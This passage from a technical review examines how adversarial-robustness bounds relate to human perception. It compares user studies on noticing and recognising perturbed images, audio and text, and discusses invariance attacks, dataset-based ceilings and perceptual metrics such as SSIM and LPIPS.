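Here P is the share of correct answers in a forced choice, γ is the share expected from guessing, and λ is the share of answers that people get wrong through inattention even when the change is obvious. a and b set the curve's position and steepness, and software finds the values that make the observed answers most likely. With γ = 0.5 and no inattention, the curve reaches 75% where people detect the change half the time.

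For single-image tests, it is safer to calculate d′ at each perturbation size and find where it reaches a stated value, because the raw flag rate also depends on how cautious people are. A straight line between the two d′ values from Zhao and colleagues reaches 1 at about 9 grey levels. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, but it is well below 16 grey levels, where their participants still flagged fewer than half of the altered images.

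### Birds, faces and ballots

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the largest of the four image studies, with 330 people recruited online. The study used photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Participants first saw labelled examples of unaltered images, one strongly altered image (8/255) and one weakly altered image (1/255). They then judged 50 images one at a time. Each of ten photographs appeared in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

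People rarely flagged images altered by one grey level (1/255), but they flagged most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka plot the flag rate for unaltered images but don't state the number. It was presumably low too, given how rarely people flagged changes of 1/255. At 8/255, d′ was at least 2.1 if that rate was 10%, and at least 1.7 if it was 20%.

They conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too conspicuous to count as successful and that small perturbations are the greater danger. This is a good reason to test small perturbations, but like the argument from automatic detectors, it is not a reason to lower the bound.

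In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) instead use perturbations to protect photographs of a person by spoiling any attempt to train an image generator on them. The owner of the photographs therefore wants the change to be invisible. The researchers showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of high-resolution face photographs at each of three perturbation bounds, with the original beside the altered version. Volunteers could answer that the first image was perturbed, the second was, or both were the same.

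The volunteers were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance for a question with three answers and conclude that changes at 4/255 are indistinguishable in practice. But they describe no identical pairs, so "both the same" was apparently never correct. Someone who saw no difference and said so every time would have scored 0%, while someone who always guessed a side would have scored about 50%. A score near one third shows pure guessing only if people spread their guesses evenly over the three answers.

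A breakdown of the wrong answers would show whether volunteers noticed the change. If they chose the unaltered photograph about as often as the altered one, they saw no difference. If they chose the unaltered photograph only 5% of the time and their other wrong answers were "the same", they detected the change in roughly 30% of pairs. Xu and colleagues report only the total error rate. They also give a score of −0.39 at 4/255 from a model of paired comparisons, but this is just z(0.35), so it adds no independent evidence.

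This uncertainty affects the threshold. If volunteers guessed correctly in a third of the pairs where they saw no change, they detected the change in about 2.5%, 41% and 82% of pairs at the three bounds, and the 50% detection point is near 10 grey levels. If they never guessed, the reported percentages are the detection rates and the 50% point is near 6.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, needed a limit for altered ballot bubbles. They gave six American election security experts printed examples, made with six kinds of attack against four classifiers, and asked which level was imperceptible. For L-infinity attacks the options were 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 grey levels. Each expert made one choice for each classifier:

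| Classifier attacked | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 3 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Kamal and colleagues adopted the most common choice, 16/255, for all four classifiers. But nine of the 24 choices were lower, and for patterns made against CaiT, a transformer network, no expert chose a level above 8/255. If a choice marks the highest level an expert would accept, all six experts rejected 16/255 for the CaiT patterns. A limit meant to keep changes unnoticed should start from the patterns for which experts chose the lowest levels, because what inspectors see depends on the attacker's choice of pattern as well as the perturbation size.

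### Why the results disagree

The published figures do not measure the same thing:

| Study | Measure | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | altered images flagged | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | pairs answered correctly, three options | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | altered images flagged | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Kamal and colleagues | expert choices below this level | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

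Caution may explain part of the gap between the two single-image studies, but it cannot explain all of it. With a d′ of 0.88, the participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues would have had to flag 48% of the unaltered images to flag 80% of the altered ones at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed nearly all of the weakest changes, so they were not flagging images that freely. The bird photographs were therefore probably easier to judge.

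Training is one likely reason. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants what a perturbation looked like, then showed them five versions of each bird image, so people could learn what the clean version looked like. Zhao and colleagues don't mention doing either. Four in five of the bird images were also altered, compared with half of the images in Zhao and colleagues' study, which may have encouraged people to answer "perturbed" more often.

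How noticeable a change is also depends on the attack's pattern. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues gave ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and told them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from the new attack. Because all 40 images were altered and people had to pick half of them, these percentages only rank the attacks. SSA-CWA changed colour values slightly more than AnyAttack on average, by about 15 grey levels against 14, yet people picked it much less often. The two least noticeable attacks made smaller changes within the same limit, averaging about 8 and 10 grey levels.

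The ballot experts' choices support the same conclusion. When the attack could change at most 20 of the 2,000 pixels in a bubble, their most common choice rose from 16/255 to 64/255, and no expert chose less than 32/255.

Image content probably contributes too, though none of the four studies isolated its effect. Bird photographs often have open sky or a blurred background, and Wang and Bovik showed that noise is easy to see in smooth areas. People are also practised at looking at faces. A ballot bubble is mostly blank paper, which should make noise easy to see, but it measures only 40 × 50 pixels and the experts saw it in print.

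Printing changes the perturbation. Kamal and colleagues compared the noise in their files with the noise left after printing and scanning. For L-infinity attacks, the typical difference was 0.062, or about 16 grey levels, which is as large as the bound they adopted. The experts' 16/255 therefore describes the perturbation in the file sent to the printer and cannot serve as a limit for images on a screen.

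These differences in design explain more of the disagreement than sample size does. Redgrave and Czajka collected about 3,300 answers at each level and Xu and colleagues 780, enough to keep chance variation to a few percentage points unless the participants or images varied a great deal. The 24 choices by six experts are much weaker evidence. Even with a larger sample, Xu and colleagues could not have known which correct answers were guesses.

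The thresholds differ less than the raw rates do once guessing and caution are accounted for. They are about 4 grey levels for the birds, 6 to 10 for the faces and 9 for the images that Zhao and colleagues altered. These are rough estimates from few perturbation sizes, and none of the three teams fitted a detection curve. Still, they show that 8/255 is a poor general definition of "imperceptible" for photographs on a screen, and that 16/255 is worse. All the participants knew they were looking for changes, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably miss more.

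This comparison cannot include results measured in other norms. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an L2 change of 1 as barely noticeable, but a change of that size looks quite different when spread over a whole photograph than when concentrated in one pixel.

### Altered text

Readers can see every letter of a text but may not notice that someone has tampered with the wording. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" in "the service was awful" raises no suspicion, while replacing "service" with "serving" might. A limit on the number of words changed would treat these changes alike, because each replaces one word.

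*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 texts, including originals and versions altered by nine attacks. The survey measured naturalness, or whether a text seemed to be written by a human, and validity, or whether it kept the relevant meaning. Many alterations changed how people understood the text. This is a failure of recognition, and it can happen even when the wording looks natural. Text surveys need originals for comparison, just as visual tests need unaltered images, because genuine reviews and messages can also read oddly.

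### Altered sound

Audio does have a counterpart to the pixel norm, the largest change to any sample of the recording, but its audibility depends on the sound around it. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes a change of 500 units as fairly perceptible and also reports the loudness of the perturbation δ relative to the recording x:

relative loudness = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ) − 20 · log₁₀(peak of x)

If a recording peaks at 10,000 units, a perturbation that peaks at 500 is 26 decibels quieter. If the recording peaks at 1,000, the same perturbation is only 6 decibels quieter and much easier to hear. Comparing peaks this way ignores pitch and timing, which matter because a loud sound can hide a quieter one that is close to it in pitch and time. This effect is called masking, and some attacks try to keep their changes quiet enough to be masked.

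*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested whether listeners notice changes to audio. Its "robust" attacks keep working after simulated room acoustics distort the sound, and one version also uses masking.

| Question | Unaltered | Robust attack | Robust attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? ("yes") | 6% | 100% | 83% |
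| Which clip is the original? (correct) | – | 97% | 89% |
| Are the clips identical? ("no") | – | 95% | 71% |

Masking made the changes harder to hear, but 83% of listeners still heard noise in the clip, so the label "imperceptible" does not fit. With 6% false alarms, d′ is 2.5. It is lower, 1.7, for the question about which clip was the original, perhaps because hearing noise and choosing the original are slightly different tasks. By either measure, listeners detected these changes better than Zhao and colleagues' participants detected image changes at 8/255.

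Listening conditions need the same care as viewing conditions. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) recorded whether participants used headphones or speakers, how noisy their surroundings were and how well they understood spoken English. The survey's audio player also showed a small image of each clip's waveform, so participants could in principle have seen a change they did not hear.

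*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports listening tests with 200 volunteers, including 45,000 forced choices between altered versions of the same piece of music. Because both clips in each choice were altered, the answers show which attack sounds closer to the original but not whether people notice the alteration, so they don't provide a detection threshold.

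The MUSHRA test, a standard method for grading sound quality, avoids this by hiding an unaltered copy among the clips, along with a deliberately poor one. If listeners grade an altered clip below the hidden copy, they can hear the change. *Dompteur* (2021) used this test on speech, music and birdsong to evaluate a defence for speech recognition. The altered clips that still worked against the defence contained audible noise. Such a defence doesn't have to withstand every perturbation, as long as someone is listening and can act on what they hear.

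## Testing when people stop recognising the original content

People can often recognise content even when they notice the perturbation, as with a sentence spoken over noise or a grainy photograph of a horse. The recognition threshold, the perturbation size at which people stop recognising the original content, sets an upper limit on epsilon because a model should change its answer once the content has changed.

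*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* defines this ceiling for a single input. Let O(x) be the label that people would give an input x, or the symbol ⊥ if they could not label it at all. If the original label is y, the smallest perturbation that changes the class has size

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

The definition leaves out changes that only make an image unreadable. These changes also matter when setting a threshold, because an unreadable image has no correct answer.

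ε*(x) differs from image to image, so a single epsilon needs a stated tolerance, such as the size at which people relabel 5% of the test images. Like attacks on a model, human tests can only bound this distance from above, since a better-chosen change might have worked where one failed.

### The CIFAR-10 benchmark at 8/255

The designers of RobustBench chose perturbation bounds within which an image's true label should stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with their own network, which holds the robustness record and still ranks first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

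Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images. They chose among the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater. The three people gave the original label to about 1,675 of them on average, or 64%, and GPT-4 to 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of

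(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

They then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. On 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added features of that class, such as a bird or a dog. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%.

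The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. A perturbation of 8/255 is therefore too large if the limit is 5% of images losing their label, but acceptable if the limit is 10%. A model that classified images exactly as people do would score about 90% on the benchmark, so a score close to 100% would suggest that the model's predictions did not reflect real changes in content.

These estimates are rough. The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, which implies a clean accuracy of 85% if the drop is relative and 89% if it is in percentage points. The attack therefore accounts for about six of the 9.5 points of estimated human error. The network misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so the set probably contains many hard images. The validity rule considers only answers to the attacked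 versions, so it can also reject an image that was unreadable before the attack.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images pushes the estimate the other way. If people got 2% of those wrong, their overall accuracy would be 89.0%. Three colleagues who know the dataset and the study's purpose are also a poor sample of people in general. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of participants and put some images online as a quiz so that others could add answers.

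All the images came from attacks on a single robust network. Perturbations made against ordinary networks affect people much less, so the same test on an ordinary network would probably have produced fewer invalid images. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, not the raters. A different change within 8/255 could probably make some of the images that raters still recognised unrecognisable, so the true share of images for which this bound is too large may be higher than 7.3%.

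The closest thing to a replication is an informal test described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The audience at a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, saw attacked images and chose from a short list of classes. They agreed with the attack's target, for example calling a house a road. The note concludes that a change of 8/255 can alter the perceived class. The short list weakens this evidence. In experiments reported in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people's agreement with networks depended on the answers on offer, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for this and other features of the design.

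### Changing a digit while the model's answer stays the same

Bartoldson and colleagues showed raters only the images that the network got wrong, so removing invalid images could only raise the network's score. If an attack changed what an image showed and the network kept the old label, the benchmark still counted the network's answer as correct. An invariance attack looks for such cases by searching for a perturbation within the bound that changes the label people give but not the model's.

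In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) automated the search for MNIST digits without using the model under test. For a given digit, their program takes training images of other digits, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them slightly, and picks one that is close to the original. In the L-infinity version, it then moves each pixel of the original towards that image by up to the bound. In the L0 version, it keeps only the groups of differing pixels needed to change the digit, which average about 26 of the 784 pixels in total.

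Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The 2020 paper on trade-offs repeats these results and adds a larger bound and digits that one of the researchers edited by hand:

| Perturbation | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

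The paper states that a digit counts as relabelled if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label. However, its counts for the L0 attack are 55 relabelled, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, and it gives 14 relabelled digits instead of 21 for the L-infinity attack at 0.3. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common answer was new. Under the 70% rule, a simple program still changed the label people gave to about one digit in seven within the customary MNIST bound of 0.3.

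Goodfellow and colleagues argued for large MNIST bounds on the grounds that people can read such images without difficulty. They were considering noise added to make a classifier fail, and people can read a digit through a good deal of it. But a change of the same size can also turn the image into a different digit.

For one certified network, a proof showed that at least 87% of its answers on test digits were correct and would stay the same under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even when the image has changed enough that the answer should change.

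It is less clear how much worse robust networks are than ordinary ones. In the 2020 results, on 21 digits that people had relabelled after perturbations of size 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on seven (33%) and a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. This is a small sample, and the undefended network in the 2019 version scored 0%. On the L0 examples, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time in 2020 but 54% in 2019, when it was slightly below the network trained against L-infinity attacks, at 56%.

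A better test holds the training method fixed and varies the bound. When the researchers trained a series of networks at L-infinity bounds from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed less with people as the bound grew. Even networks trained at 0.1 or less agreed with people less than a network without robustness training did. A network can meet a robustness requirement of 0.1 without ignoring a change of 0.3, so these networks had become insensitive to much larger changes than their training required.

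### The trade-off behind a single bound

The 2020 paper gives a general reason why a norm bound causes errors whether epsilon is small or large. Suppose one alteration to an image is harmless, and another, smaller in the chosen norm, changes the image's class. If epsilon is below the size of the class-changing alteration, the requirement does not cover the harmless one, and the model may misclassify it. If epsilon is large enough to cover the harmless alteration, it also covers the class-changing one, so a model that meets the requirement must misclassify the class-changing one.

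The researchers show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. If the photograph is 224 × 224, brightening the whole picture by 20 grey levels is an L2 change of about 30, but the picture still shows a goldfinch. A bound large enough to cover the brighter picture, such as 31, therefore also requires a model to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Lowering the bound to 18 excludes the pineapple, but a model that meets it may misclassify the brighter picture. The same problem arises whenever the object is small, because covering it takes only a small L2 change.

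Using another distance measure would not remove the problem entirely. If a measure always placed an image closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class, giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would always match human judgement. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

Excessively robust networks can still score well on ordinary test sets, because those sets lack the kinds of images these networks get wrong. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels alone helps to identify an 8, even under L-infinity noise of 0.4. A network that relies on such a feature can misclassify a digit that someone has redrawn. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large bounds still agreed less often than an undefended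 network.

### Small perturbations that shift people's answers

The invariance attacks redraw part of a digit, but several teams have asked whether the less obvious patterns that fool networks also affect people's answers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested this under conditions where even a weak influence would show. The researchers designed each perturbation, of 32 grey levels, to fool ten networks at once. They flashed each picture briefly and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that the picture carried the same noise in the wrong places.

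*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so they still classified more than 86% of the attacked pictures correctly at 32 grey levels.

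Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether smaller perturbations influence human judgement. They showed about 390 people pairs of nearly identical pictures with no time limit. For example, both pictures might show the same omelette, one perturbed to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat and the other perturbed towards another class. Participants then had to choose which looked more like a cat. At a perturbation of only 2 grey levels, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

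The human effect is small but statistically reliable, and it grew with perturbation size. It does not lower the recognition threshold to 2 grey levels, since people made few errors when naming single pictures even at 16. When forced to choose between two pictures of omelettes, people can show a slight bias towards "cat" even if they would never call either picture a cat.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found perturbations that stopped people recognising the original content of photographs. They showed each perturbed 224 × 224 pixel photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who picked one of nine animal categories. The researchers mixed in circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected for this. They made some perturbations against an ordinary network and others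 against networks trained to resist attacks.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people. When perturbations with an L2 size of 30 came from a network trained at an L2 bound of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short exposure does not explain the result.

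An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs (about 130), but large compared with the usual robustness bounds. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 20 grey levels, whereas changing every value by 8/255 at this resolution gives an L2 size of only 12.2. The 90% figure therefore does not show that 8/255 is too large for photographs of this kind.

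The experiment also shows that a recognition test has to include attacks on robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise up to an L2 size of 30 leaves people's recognition intact, and that attacks on ordinary networks leave it nearly intact. A tester who tried only those would set the ceiling far too high. A robust network is a better but imperfect guide, because people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar robust network did before their answers changed equally often.

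### Large changes that leave the content intact

People can also recognise pictures after changes far larger than any customary bound allows. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid a semi-transparent mask of geometric shapes over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Six people labelled 25 photographs at each of four opacities (0, 64, 96 and 128) without a time limit. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity, while several of the five networks tested became much less accurate from 64 onwards.

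If the opacities are on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the heaviest mask moves each covered pixel about halfway to the mask's colour. This change can exceed 100 grey levels, many times the 8 that were enough to spoil some CIFAR-10 pictures. Resolution explains part of the difference, since a 32 × 32 picture has little detail. The pattern of the change also matters, because the mask was a fixed design that covered parts of the object and left others recognisable, while the attacks on robust networks altered the features that identify the object.

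The study is small, with 150 answers per level, and its ten classes are easy to tell apart. People might do much worse at distinguishing similar breeds of dog through the same mask. Even so, the study shows that a recognition ceiling measured for one kind of change cannot be used for another. A content filter's answer may need to stay the same under an obvious overlay of 100 grey levels, but change when the image is redrawn with a difference of 10.

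### Estimating a ceiling without people

Human labels are slow to collect, and a dataset already contains some information about how far apart its classes lie. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured the L2 distance from each of m training images to the nearest one with a different label, and took the average:

κ = (1/m) · Σᵢ min { ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ : yⱼ ≠ yᵢ }

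After scaling every image to an L2 norm of 1, they found a κ of 0.72 for handwritten 4s against 5s and 0.39 for CIFAR-10 aeroplanes against cars. They used κ to judge how fragile classifiers were. Their aeroplane and car classifiers changed their answers after average perturbations of 0.03 to 0.06, far less than it takes to turn one class into the other.

Mangal and colleagues' guarantee requires classes to be at least 2ε apart, so ε can be at most half the smallest distance between them. If ε were larger, a point midway between the closest two examples from different classes would be within ε of both, and no single label could be right for both.

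This ceiling can be much too high, because the dataset may lack images that fall between two classes. The MNIST 7 and 9 mentioned earlier are 0.996 apart in L-infinity, so that pair would allow an epsilon of almost 0.5. Yet people relabelled 88% of the digits that a researcher had edited by up to 0.4. The ceiling also depends on the size of the dataset, because adding images can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. The ceiling can also be too low, since a single mislabelled duplicate reduces the smallest distance to zero.

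A second approach measures how much the classes overlap once an attacker can move the inputs. Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement to tell apart two equally common classes. The measurement is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in class A and from 8 to 18 in class B. Without an attacker, the best possible classifier misclassifies 10% of cases, because values between 8 and 10 could belong to either class. If an attacker can shift each value by 1, a class A value of 8 and a class B value of 10 can both become 9, and the lowest possible error rises to 20%. With shifts of 4, it reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

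Such a calculation gives an upper limit on the accuracy of every possible model, but it requires knowing how each class is distributed. Nobody knows this for photographs, so any estimate depends on how the analyst fills the gaps between known images. The calculation also doesn't determine how much error is acceptable. In the example, the epsilon of 1 corresponds to a 20% error limit, which has to be justified separately.

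Fawzi and colleagues derived limits that need less information but apply only to particular kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier without a constant term and two equally common classes, the average minimal adversarial distance is at most

½ · ‖mean of class 1 − mean of class 2‖₂ + 2MR

where M is the largest L2 norm of any image and R is the classifier's error rate. For the 4s and 5s, the first term is 0.14. The corresponding term for quadratic classifiers, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, is 1.4. The digits are the same and people read them equally well, so a tenfold difference in the limit can reflect only the type of classifier.

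Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a ceiling on robust accuracy from how it improves with larger networks and more and better training data. Extrapolated to unlimited resources, their main formula levels off near 90%, which they note is close to their human estimate of 90.46%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Their alternative formula, converted to accuracy in the same way, levels off at about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks under one training method, and at least a third of the human error in their study would have occurred without any attack.

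## Using a perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm

A perceptual distance measures how different two inputs are, and researchers build or train it to follow human judgements of similarity. If it followed them perfectly, a single epsilon could limit noise, shifts and recolouring to the same level of visibility, which no pixel norm can do. Existing perceptual distances come closer to this than pixel norms do, but someone still has to find the value at which people start to notice a change, and attackers can manipulate many of these distances.

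### How SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS compare two images

Structural similarity (SSIM), introduced in 2004, compares small windows at the same position in both images. For two windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by values near zero. The score for a whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

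In a window with a mean of 120 grey levels and a standard deviation of 20, adding 20 to every value gives an SSIM of 0.99, while adding or subtracting 20 at random gives about 0.68, although the two changes have the same size in every Lp norm. The random change scores 0.93 in a busy window with a standard deviation of 50 and 0.21 in an almost smooth one with a standard deviation of 5. These scores are consistent with Wang and Bovik's demonstrations that brightening looks mild and that texture hides noise. However, SSIM compares pixels at fixed positions, so shifting the image slightly can lower the score sharply.

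Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the internal activations of an image classifier. Each layer l of the network produces a grid of hₗ × wₗ positions with a list of numbers at each. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, giving ĝₗ(x)ᵢ at position i, and computes

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / hₗwₗ) · Σᵢ ‖aₗ ⊙ (ĝₗ(x)ᵢ − ĝₗ(y)ᵢ)‖₂²

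where aₗ contains a weight for each number in the list and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The weights come from human choices in a dataset called BAPPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 64 × 64 pixel patches from real images, altered by several types of corruption. People saw an original patch with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. These choices rank distortions, but they don't show whether anyone would have noticed either one.

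DISTS, a later measure, applies an SSIM-like formula to a network's activations. It compares statistics taken over the whole image, so two different patches of grass can score as similar. This makes it useful for judging whether content has survived, but less useful for predicting whether someone comparing the patches side by side would see a difference.

### Training and testing within an LPIPS bound

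Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define a threat model. Ideally, an attacker could make any change too small for people to detect. Nobody can compute the true perceptual distance, so they allowed any image x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

and φ(x) lists all the scaled activations, each layer divided by √(hₗwₗ). This version leaves out the human-trained weights and takes a square root, so its values are not on the same scale as ordinary LPIPS. The scale also depends on the network. Distances from AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to be about twice those from a newer network, ResNet-50.

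Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) both search for adversarial images within a set LPIPS distance of the original. Perceptual PGD takes a series of steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves this bound. LPA instead penalises images outside the bound, increases the penalty tenfold if the result is still outside, and pulls the image back at the end if necessary.

A study tested whether LPIPS matches human perception by collecting about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and answered "same" or "different". They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table shows how often participants answered "different" for each attack at three bounds.

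| Attack | Bounds | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4, 8 grey levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 grey levels | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial warping | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
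| LPA | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average AlexNet distance for an attack correlated closely with the share of people who noticed it (r = 0.94). Even a network with random weights did better than L2. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare different kinds of attack, but a correlation between averages can be high even if the distance is often wrong about single images.

The last two rows show that an LPIPS bound does not determine how often people notice the changes. At a bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the perceptual PGD images and 27% of the LPA images. Perceptual PGD may have stayed further below the bound, or LPA may have made visible changes that the AlexNet-based distance underestimates.

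Laidlaw and colleagues used 0.5, the medium bound, for their main perceptual attacks. For CIFAR-10 training, they used 0.5 when they measured distance with the classifier being trained and 1.0 when they measured it with AlexNet, because the same test attacks had an average distance of 0.88 on a perceptually trained classifier and 1.13 on AlexNet. The user study covered only ImageNet-100, so it does not show what people would notice at either bound on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images.

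Their defence, perceptual adversarial training, trains a classifier on attacks within the LPIPS bound. They tested it against the narrower attacks in the table, none of which were used in training. On ImageNet-100, the best version classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training. On CIFAR-10, they left out the JPEG attack. The best result under the other four was 27.8%, compared with 1.0% after L-infinity training and 21.4% after training on the worst of the four attacks for each image.

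In exchange for this breadth, the same CIFAR-10 network was less accurate than the network trained for L-infinity attacks, both on unaltered images (71.6% versus 86.8%) and under L-infinity attack at 8/255 (28.7% versus 49.0%). The result also depended heavily on the training bound. For the version that computed the distance itself, lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced accuracy under all four attacks from 21.9% to 4.9%.

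No tested model came close to meeting a requirement of robustness at an LPIPS bound of 0.5. At that bound, LPA reduced the accuracy of the most resistant networks to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. People noticed 27% of LPA's changes at this bound on ImageNet-100, so some of those failures came from visible changes, but most probably did not.

### Reference values from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers give typical LPIPS and SSIM values for attacks at common L-infinity bounds. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured a large set of attacked 256 × 256 images that they made for testing detectors of AI-generated images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured attacks that change how confident a model appears without changing its answer, along with two harmless operations for comparison.

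| Change | Measured by | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack at 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack at 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.63 |
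| Attack at 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.47 |

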